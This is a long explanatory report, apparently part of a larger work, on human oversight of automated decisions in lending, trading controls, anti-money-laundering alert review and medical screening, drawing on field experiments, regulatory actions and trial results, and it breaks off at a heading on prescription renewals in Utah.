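Like clinicians, loan officers can reject a tool's good advice. But they may also know something about a borrower that isn't in the model's data, such as a bakery's new supply contract. Models can also handle unusual applicants badly, such as an engineer who has just moved from abroad and has a good salary but no local credit history.

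Discretion also has drawbacks. Two officers may decide differently on the same application. An officer may approve a friend's loan, or approve weak applications because his bonus depends on how much he lends. He may also find it easier to trust people who resemble him. The bank records all of these decisions as overrides, along with the ones based on real information.

An override can change both the bank's profit and how equally the bank treats similar applicants, and one that raises profit can still be unfair.

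### A slider for credit limits

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of discretion at 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering each limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half still saw only the recommended limit.

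The suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, the fall in late payments was 13% larger for these suppliers than for the others.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. This suggests that the suppliers' own knowledge helped only where the model had very little information.

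The slider made late payments worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But orders rose much more for suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues suggest that these suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment would classify accepting that risk as a mistake. The experiment did not measure profit, so it does not show whether the extra sales were worth the risk.

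Many suppliers could already depart from the recommended limits without the slider, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones. Suppliers also deal with their customers regularly and may visit their premises, so they usually know more about them than a loan officer who meets an applicant once.

### Car loans with and without underwriters

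In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied a car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 loan applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates and earned 10.2% more profit per loan. Their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms, so if 10% of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have.

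The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider near approval thresholds where underwriters' interests could conflict with the lender's. Indarte (2021), discussing the study, summarises this as people doing worst where they had most to gain from manipulating the application.

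This seems to contradict the slider experiment, in which people helped most with the borrowers who were hardest for the model to assess. The likely explanation is that people don't always know more than the model about hard cases. A supplier may know from years of trading that a small customer always pays in the end. But a car-loan underwriter probably works from much the same application as the algorithm, so a complicated file gives him more chances to make a mistake but no advantage.

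The car lender also had people replace the algorithm rather than check its decisions. The experiment shows that full human underwriting was less profitable, but it did not test whether letting an underwriter override the algorithm in a few cases would have made decisions worse.

### Fewer overrides, better chosen

Recent field studies look at loan officers who do see an algorithm's advice. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to the paper's slides, the company used only human judgement until 2020 and only AI from 2021, then gave loan officers the final decision again in mid-2023.

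Officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information (facts that are hard to put into numbers, such as an owner's reputation). They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Both results fit the earlier experiments. But the company did not assign soft information at random, and officers may have had more of it about firms that were safer anyway.

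In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment on how to make overrides more accurate. Some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that seeing the factors did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but made their overrides more likely to be right.

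Overrides were most useful when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors given for it, as when it might recommend refusing a loan but list the applicant's excellent repayment record as a main factor. Evaluators who noticed such conflicts corrected wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

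Selectivity was so important because the algorithm was already highly accurate. If a tool errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who overturns an additional 1% of its correct recommendations must correct an additional 19% of its errors to keep overall accuracy the same.

Explanations helped these evaluators more than they helped the hospital clinicians who followed a biased model despite seeing that it had relied on bone density. This may be because loan evaluators work with repayment records and incomes every day and can easily tell when one of them is misleading.

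Some evidence also suggests that explanations can make lending fairer. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did best when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations, a combination that made their predictions more accurate and reduced gender bias.

### Professionals with a biased tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct a tool that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job.

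The applicants were 528 real people from the two countries. For the lending task, each had received a "loan" of 100 units, which the researchers tripled to 300, and had decided how much to send back. The professionals could see an applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

One group of professionals worked without AI. A second group used a "generic" AI that included gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans. A third group used a "fair" AI that ignored both traits. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

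Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when either AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed a coin. The bankers paid for this in lower repayments, as the figures in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, show:

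| Average repayment on a loan of 100 | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers with the generic AI earned about 10 units per loan and could have earned about 20 by following it. The researchers had trained both AIs on these same applicants, so the figures probably overstate how well the AIs would do with new ones. The table also shows the cost of fairness, since the AI that ignored gender and nationality picked applicants who repaid about 5 units less than the generic AI's picks.

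The participants' frequent overrides did not remove the generic AI's bias. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, they became less likely to choose Italians and favoured men instead of women. The longer report is less clear about gender, because one passage describes the same change as a reduction in discrimination against men. With the fair AI, the gender preference disappeared, but German participants still tended to prefer Germans.

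The participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. This eases the worry that people would use a fair tool as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, but it also means that a fair tool did not stop them from acting on their preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

These results are a fairly weak guide to real lending. Repayment in the experiment depended on an applicant's generosity rather than income, and bankers earned only €4.40 on average. The professions also differed in ways the combined results don't show, as bankers without AI did not discriminate significantly by gender or nationality. The experiment is stronger evidence against the assumption behind much oversight policy that people will correct a tool's bias if they know it may be biased.

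### Why fair-lending examiners check overrides

US examiners had long treated overrides as a possible sign of discrimination. A bank that decides purely by score gives applicants with the same score the same answer, but officers who can make exceptions may make them more readily for some groups than for others. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant worse because of a trait such as race or sex.

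The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance for national banks, warned that examiners would "focus particularly on overrides". It defined two rates that banks should measure. The low-side override rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off score whom the bank approves anyway. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom it refuses.

In the earlier example, a model rejected 200 small firms and loan officers approved 50 of them, so the low-side override rate was 25%. Suppose men owned 100 of the 200 firms and women owned the other 100.

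| | Firms owned by men | Firms owned by women |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model | 100 | 100 |
| Approved by override | 35 | 15 |
| Later defaulted | 5 | 1 |

The model treated firms owned by men and women alike, but officers were more than twice as likely to overturn a rejection when a man owned the firm. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 500 times. After an override, firms owned by women defaulted less often. This could mean that officers held them to a higher standard, but six defaults are far too few to tell.

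The gap does not prove discrimination, because the men's firms may have had scores closer to the cut-off or stronger contracts. Examiners would therefore compare individual files, such as those of a woman's firm that the bank refused at 590 points and a man's firm that it approved at about the same score. If both firms had new supply contracts and the officer counted only the man's, the bank would struggle to explain the difference.

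Overrides that improve loan outcomes can still be unfair. Suppose officers had met the owners of all 35 men's firms at a local business club and learned about their contracts there, and every firm had repaid its loan. Each override would have been well informed and profitable. But if nobody had asked the women about their contracts, the bank would still have given the men help that it did not give the women. The OCC told banks to offer all applicants similar assistance and to set rules on who could override a score and when.

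### What banks no longer have to track

The OCC's 1997 guidance divided overrides into three kinds. Policy overrides follow a bank's special rule for certain applications. Informational overrides are based on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides are based on "gut feeling". Banks had to be able to count each kind and measure how the loans performed, and the OCC wanted them to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective.

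Some banks sent applicants with scores between 190 and 210 to an analyst and left those decisions out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and closed the loophole, because decisions near the cut-off are useful evidence of how well a model works for marginal applicants. These are also the cases where a little favouritism can change the result.

In April 2026 the OCC withdrew this guidance together with SR 11-7. The new model-risk guidance does not replace the detailed material on analysing overrides, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). European capital rules still require banks with internal rating models to record and analyse overrides.

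The withdrawal did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in home loans. The list of withdrawn documents also did not include the OCC's fair-lending examination booklet, which has an appendix on credit scoring and overrides. So an examiner can still ask why a bank made an exception for one applicant and not another, but a bank that has stopped sorting its overrides by reason may be unable to answer.

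Other federal changes since 2025 concern disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group disproportionately without enough business justification. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also moved to remove disparate impact from Regulation B.

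These changes mostly reduce the legal risk from the model, since a biased score usually relies on data that looks neutral. They do much less to reduce the risk from a loan officer who makes exceptions for men but not women, because that is disparate treatment. A cautious bank might respond by allowing fewer overrides, which would protect it from such claims but leave applicants with less protection if the score itself were biased.

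Regulation B also requires a lender to have specific reasons for a refusal, so a high-side override should leave some written explanation. The lender does not have to explain an approval to the applicant, but officers can most easily favour people they know through low-side overrides. A bank that wants to find such favouritism has to ask officers for their reasons for both kinds of override.

### Does medicine really treat individual judgement differently?

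The World Medical Association expects doctors to override a tool when a patient is unusual, but a loan officer who does so for an unusual borrower may have to show that he would have done the same for anyone.

Some of this difference is justified. The doctor is supposed to choose what is best for the patient, while the loan officer decides whether the bank should take a risk. An extra scan for one patient also rarely takes anything away from another, except where beds, organs or staff are scarce.

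But clinicians can treat patients unequally too. The US Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment* found that patients from racial and ethnic minorities tended to receive worse care than white patients, even when their insurance and income were similar. Letting doctors depart from a tool therefore does not guarantee equal care.

Hospitals can't rely on doctors to correct a biased tool either. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra-care programmes. The software used predicted spending as a measure of need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Changing what the software predicted would have corrected far more.

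Individual judgement is sometimes the remedy in lending too. The woman who was refused a car loan because of a bill she had already paid needs somebody to look at her case, which is why European law gives her a right to human intervention. The sectors therefore differ more in what their rules require people to check than in how doctors and loan officers behave. Fair-lending examiners look for unequal overrides. The federal rule on patient care decision support tools requires hospitals to look for discrimination in the tools, but not to compare clinicians' overrides between groups of patients.

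Hospitals could use the examiners' method to check, for example, whether clinicians dismissed sepsis alerts with similar risk scores more often for women than for men. A difference alone would not show bias, because the tool might raise more false alarms for women. The hospital would also have to check how many patients with dismissed alerts in each group turned out to have sepsis.

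## What replaces full human review in trading and money-laundering checks?

A loan officer can usually take hours or days to decide whether to override the software. Trading software can send thousands of orders in a second, too fast for anyone to check each one before it takes effect, so trading firms rely mainly on automatic limits that people set in advance. Anti-money-laundering software leaves time for people to check its alerts, but it can produce more than a bank's staff can examine properly. Banks respond by hiring analysts and, increasingly, by using more software to decide which alerts the analysts see.

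### Limits that act before an order is sent

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself above a credit or capital threshold. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

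The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists the controls in more detail. The figures in these examples are made up.

| Control | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | An order to sell a €50 share for €20 | The system blocks the order |
| Maximum value or volume | A €40 million order from a desk with a €10 million limit | The system blocks the order |
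| Maximum number of messages | 5,000 orders and cancellations in a second, with a limit of 1,000 | The system stops sending messages |
| Maximum number of repetitions | A strategy runs 100 times, which is its limit | The system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on |

Under this regulation, the trader and an independent risk team must still monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. People review individual orders only in the few exceptional cases where the firm still wants to send an order that a limit has blocked. The risk team must then verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

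A firm can't avoid these rules by having a trader approve every order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding advice from the EU's securities regulator, still counts such trading as algorithmic if software set the price, timing or quantity. The EU AI Act adds little because trading is not on its list of high-risk uses. ESMA also warns that small adjustments to an AI trading system can add up to a major, untested change.

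### Knight Capital: warnings that nobody read

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update. A technician installed the new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges, and nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order activated it. The old program could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders.

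Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 market open, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that identified an error in the order software. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen showed neither the limit nor any alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well.

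Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading in about a second. If staff had relied on an alert that took five seconds to appear, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades before anyone could read it.

The warnings would still have been useful even with blocks in place. The emails began almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and an employee who understood them could have prevented the whole loss. They failed because no one was responsible for reading them.

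Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order software failed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data. Knight fixed that problem but did not broadly reconsider how it prevented mistaken orders.

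### Citigroup: 711 warnings and a missing limit

Citigroup's London trading business had both warnings and blocks on 2 May 2022, when a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share-index units instead of the field for their value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created orders for 349 different stocks, worth $444 billion in total.

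The trader checked the value before continuing. But a price feed was unavailable, so the system multiplied 58 million by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest as soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without scrolling through the list. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

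| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at order entry | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | $163 billion |
| They were still waiting when the trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped most of the sale. The trading software spread the orders over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel the rest after about 14 minutes. By then a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

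The staff assigned to monitor trading contributed almost nothing. The team responsible for these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

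The hard blocks were also poorly chosen. They applied a $2 billion limit to each company's shares separately, so an order for $1.9 billion of one company's shares could pass even though the whole sale should have been $58 million. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of such a sale since 2013. The same limit in London would have cancelled all the orders, but Citigroup didn't add it there until 11 days after the error.

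Traders had little reason to read the warnings carefully. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader indicated that the same window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that nobody monitored whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately. Frequent warnings had probably made each one less noticeable, as with sepsis alerts in hospitals.

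ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order. It also suggests that several soft blocks in a row should alert the monitoring staff. Re-entering the order might well have caught this error, since the trader would have had to choose between the two fields again.

Hard blocks need regular review too. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, the bank raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

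A hard block works well when a limit can separate mistakes from genuine business. A desk that usually trades tens of millions of dollars will rarely place a genuine order above $4 billion, and the risk team can release one if it does. No such limit works for money laundering, because a criminal's payment can look exactly like a legitimate one.

### From an alert to a report

Suppose a restaurant owner makes nine cash deposits of just under $10,000 in two weeks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals sometimes split their deposits to avoid being reported, so the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. An analyst compares the deposits with the account's history and the usual takings of a restaurant that size. She can close the alert or pass it to an investigator, who examines linked accounts, searches public records and may ask the owner for receipts.

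If the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect money laundering, it must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It generally has 30 days after it first detects the facts. Law enforcement agencies can then search the report. A mistaken report may bring an innocent customer under suspicion. If the bank closes an alert by mistake, a criminal may continue laundering money.

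The software in the earlier screening example raised 5,850 alerts, of which 900 were correct. If each alert took 20 minutes to review, analysts would need 1,950 hours and would spend 1,650 of them on false alarms. If the alerts arrived in one month and each analyst had 130 hours for reviews, the bank would need 15 analysts.

The next stage takes longer, at three hours per case. As before, suppose the analysts dismiss 60% of false alarms and 4% of real cases. They then pass on 1,980 false alarms and 864 real cases, which take the investigators 8,532 hours. The bank could save 975 hours by cutting the first review to ten minutes, but if the hurried analysts dismissed only 40% of false alarms, the investigators would need an extra 2,970 hours.

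Hurried analysts might instead close too many alerts. This would reduce the work at both stages, and it would look like an improvement because the bank would rarely find out about the crimes it had missed.

An older survey suggests that real alerts are even less productive than those in the example. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that 19 large US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that tracked follow-up, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. These figures don't show the true false-alarm rate, since several alerts can lead to one report and investigators may use a report without contacting the bank.

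### Tools that rank alerts, close them or write the investigation

A ranking tool puts the most suspicious alerts at the top of the queue. If analysts eventually review every alert, the tool saves them no time but helps them find serious cases sooner. A tool that closes low-ranked alerts does save time, but it handles those alerts autonomously, because no person checks them.

Some banks have reported large reductions in alerts. In 2023 Google said that HSBC, using Google's money-laundering software, had found two to four times as much suspicious activity with over 60% fewer alerts. A 60% reduction would cut the 1,950 hours in the example to 780. HSBC's results are good evidence that older monitoring systems wasted a lot of analysts' time, but weaker evidence about missed crimes, because neither the bank nor Google can count the laundering that no system detected.

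Suppose a tool closes the 2,340 lowest-ranked of the 5,850 alerts, and 27 of those it closes are real cases. The bank saves 780 hours of review and misses 3% of the real cases its software had flagged. To check the tool, analysts could review a random 300 of the closed alerts, which would take 100 hours. On average, they would find three or four real cases. If they found none, the bank could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closed alerts were real.

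The analysts should not see the tool's ranking when they review this sample, since it could influence them. Such tools also often learn from analysts' past decisions. If analysts have always dismissed a certain type of fraud, a tool trained on those decisions will close the same alerts, and analysts checking the sample may agree with it. Planting known laundering cases among the alerts would be a better test.

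Checks like these depend on good records. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. This saves time, but a bank that doesn't record its reasons will find it harder to tell whether its analysts and software closed the right alerts.

AI agents can now also do part of the investigator's work by collecting transactions, searching for news about the customer and drafting a report. If checking an agent's draft took 45 minutes and a full investigation took three hours, the 2,844 cases in the example would take investigators 2,133 hours instead of 8,532. There is little public evidence on how often such drafts are wrong or how many of their errors investigators catch.

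The medical experiments give some reason for caution, because dermatology doctors often abandoned a correct answer when a language model's citations seemed to support a wrong one. An investigator can also check every statement in a draft without noticing that the agent overlooked a linked account. A bank could measure this by having investigators work through some cases without the draft and comparing the results. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence, rather than on getting information faster.

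### What US regulators now expect

In April 2026, US bank regulators withdrew their 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. According to Orrick, the regulators did not replace the statement's advice on how to classify monitoring systems, avoid duplicate testing and make rapid updates. The general model-risk guidance, SR 26-2, now covers monitoring systems only if they meet its definition of a model. The OCC says this definition excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

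The restaurant owner's case could pass through three kinds of software. The guidance would not cover a fixed rule that flags repeated deposits just below $10,000. It would normally cover a machine-learning model that ranks the alert, but not an AI agent that drafts the investigation, because it excludes all agentic AI.

FinCEN also proposed new rules for money-laundering programmes on 7 April. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that three bank regulators made matching proposals that month and that the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under the proposals, banks would focus on higher-risk customers and activities, and supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. Bank regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days to review enforcement actions, according to Pillsbury (2026).

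In its proposal, FinCEN accepts that banks can't detect every suspicious transaction, as JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes. Banks could then find it easier to let software close low-risk alerts, since one missed case would not necessarily count against them.

FinCEN's director would also consider a bank's use of AI when deciding whether to support a significant enforcement action, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. Banks should not be rewarded simply for having such tools, because a tool that closes the wrong alerts makes monitoring worse. The proposal partly avoids this by referring to "demonstrable outputs" that show a programme is effective, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). But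 a bank can show how many useful reports it files much more easily than how many crimes it misses.

Two senior House Republicans asked FinCEN in June to issue a final rule that would let banks use AI throughout their anti-money-laundering programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI in fight against financial crimes* (2026). In late October, Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposals. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the agency issues the final version.

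### When the bank may not explain

Suppose the restaurant owner's deposits were honest takings from a busy summer festival. The bank files a report, closes his account and refuses him a loan. When he asks why, US law forbids the bank to tell him anything that would reveal that the report exists. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles him to the specific main reasons for the loan refusal.

The bank can partly reconcile these duties because the secrecy covers the report, not the underlying facts. If a main reason for the refusal was that the bank couldn't verify the source of his deposits, it could tell him so. It can't say that it refused him because it had reported him. Credit law doesn't help him find out why the bank closed his account, since a deposit account is not credit.

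British law has a similar conflict. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing a payment account. Exceptions apply in cases involving financial crime, so the customers under the most serious suspicion may receive the least information. "Tipping off" a customer about a report can be a criminal offence, so staff have good reason to say too little rather than too much.

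A customer may have to go to court to learn more about why a bank delayed a payment. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed that the bank's unexplained delays to four payments had cost him more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that he could require HSBC to prove at trial that it had really suspected money laundering. HSBC did so and won in 2012, more than five years after the first delay.

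The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, due to apply from July 2027, lets a bank use automated tools to decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in the decision. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report. The AI Act does not treat software for money-laundering checks as high-risk, so the regulation gives customers a protection that the Act doesn't.

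There are good reasons for the secrecy. A launderer who learns about a report can move the money or destroy evidence, and one who learns which pattern raised the alert can avoid it next time. But secrecy also removes one of the best ways to find errors. The woman who was refused a car loan could correct the record once she knew about the unpaid bill, whereas the restaurant owner doesn't know that anyone needs to see the festival receipts that could clear up the matter.

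Banks can reduce the problem by asking customers for information before deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report. Investigators routinely ask about unusual payments, and a neutral request for receipts doesn't have to reveal that the bank is considering one. If a question would alert a likely criminal, a second investigator could review the evidence without seeing the first one's conclusion. This second review is most useful before the bank closes an account, because the customer can't point out the bank's mistake.

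## When can a medical tool act without a clinician's review?

Banks already let software refuse loans and close low-ranked alerts without anyone looking at the case. Medicine has been more cautious, but clinicians are starting to review fewer of some kinds of decisions. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist instead of two read most of the mammograms in the AI group. American clinics can use software to test for diabetic eye disease without having a specialist confirm the result. In Utah, doctors may eventually check only a sample of the decisions made by an AI system that renews prescriptions.

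### One radiologist instead of two

Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram separately and settle any disagreement by discussion or with a third reader. Double reading finds some cancers that a single reader would miss, but it is a lot of work given that fewer than one in 100 of the women screened have cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized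 Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the software also highlighted suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The table combines figures from The ASCO Post, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and the medical reference service epocrates. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

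| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 5.0 | about 6.4 (29% more) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | about 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

The trial established that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. That is a strong result, given that it took 44% less reading. AusDoc reported in its headline that the AI cut interval cancers by 12%, but the rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce that gap.

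The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found about 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found after the two years. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treatment did not help those women.

The trial provides little evidence about removing radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram. Using a single reader for every scan would cut the workload by about half. The AI group was already close to that limit, so going much further would mean leaving some scans unread. Suppose a programme that screens 100,000 women stopped reading the half of scans with the lowest AI scores, and radiologists would have found one cancer in every 5,000 of those scans. The programme would save 50,000 readings and miss ten cancers. At a minute per scan, reading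 those scans would take 83 hours for each cancer found, which many programmes might consider worthwhile.

Gommers told AJMC that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. Some programmes were already doing this. Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began sending mammograms that AI scored as low-risk to only one radiologist in late 2021. Britain's National Health Service announced its own large trial in 2025 and kept two readers as its standard in the meantime.

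### An eye test that no specialist reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can lead to blindness, and patients often notice no symptoms until it is advanced. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients don't get them.

On 11 April 2018 the FDA permitted the sale of IDx-DR, the first device to detect a medical condition autonomously with AI, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018). Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software returns a result within minutes. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it hasn't and the patient should return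 in 12 months.

The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist image-reading centre. It reported a sensitivity of 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 82%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the team set the targets before the trial.

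Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The software refers 171 people, 87 of them correctly. It tells the other 829 to come back in a year, and 13 of those have the disease. A specialist examines everyone with a positive result before any treatment, so the software really acts alone only when it clears somebody. If more than 13% of patients would have skipped a specialist's appointment anyway, the clinic finds more disease with the software than by sending everyone to a specialist. (This assumes that the patients it refers do go, and that specialists miss nothing.)

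IDx-DR has no category for uncertain cases, so a clear photograph of a borderline case still gets one of its two answers. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor, which happened with about 4% of participants, and those patients need new photographs or a specialist. The limits are mostly on who may take the test. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* restricts it to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

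The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and Abràmoff has argued that other makers of autonomous tools should do the same. This is sensible because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the software's mistakes. But it is a company's commitment rather than a legal rule, and it doesn't help a patient who never made the appointment the software recommended.

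Clinics took up the technology slowly. American doctors have had a billing code for autonomous eye tests since 2021, but insurance claims from the first few years suggested that only a small fraction of people with diabetes had received one. The FDA cleared an updated version of the software in June 2022. The company had tested it on images from the original trial, and sensitivity was again just under 88%, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. Using stored images is an easy way to check that an update hasn't made the software less accurate, but it can't show how the software performs in clinics today.

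### Prescription renewals in Utah

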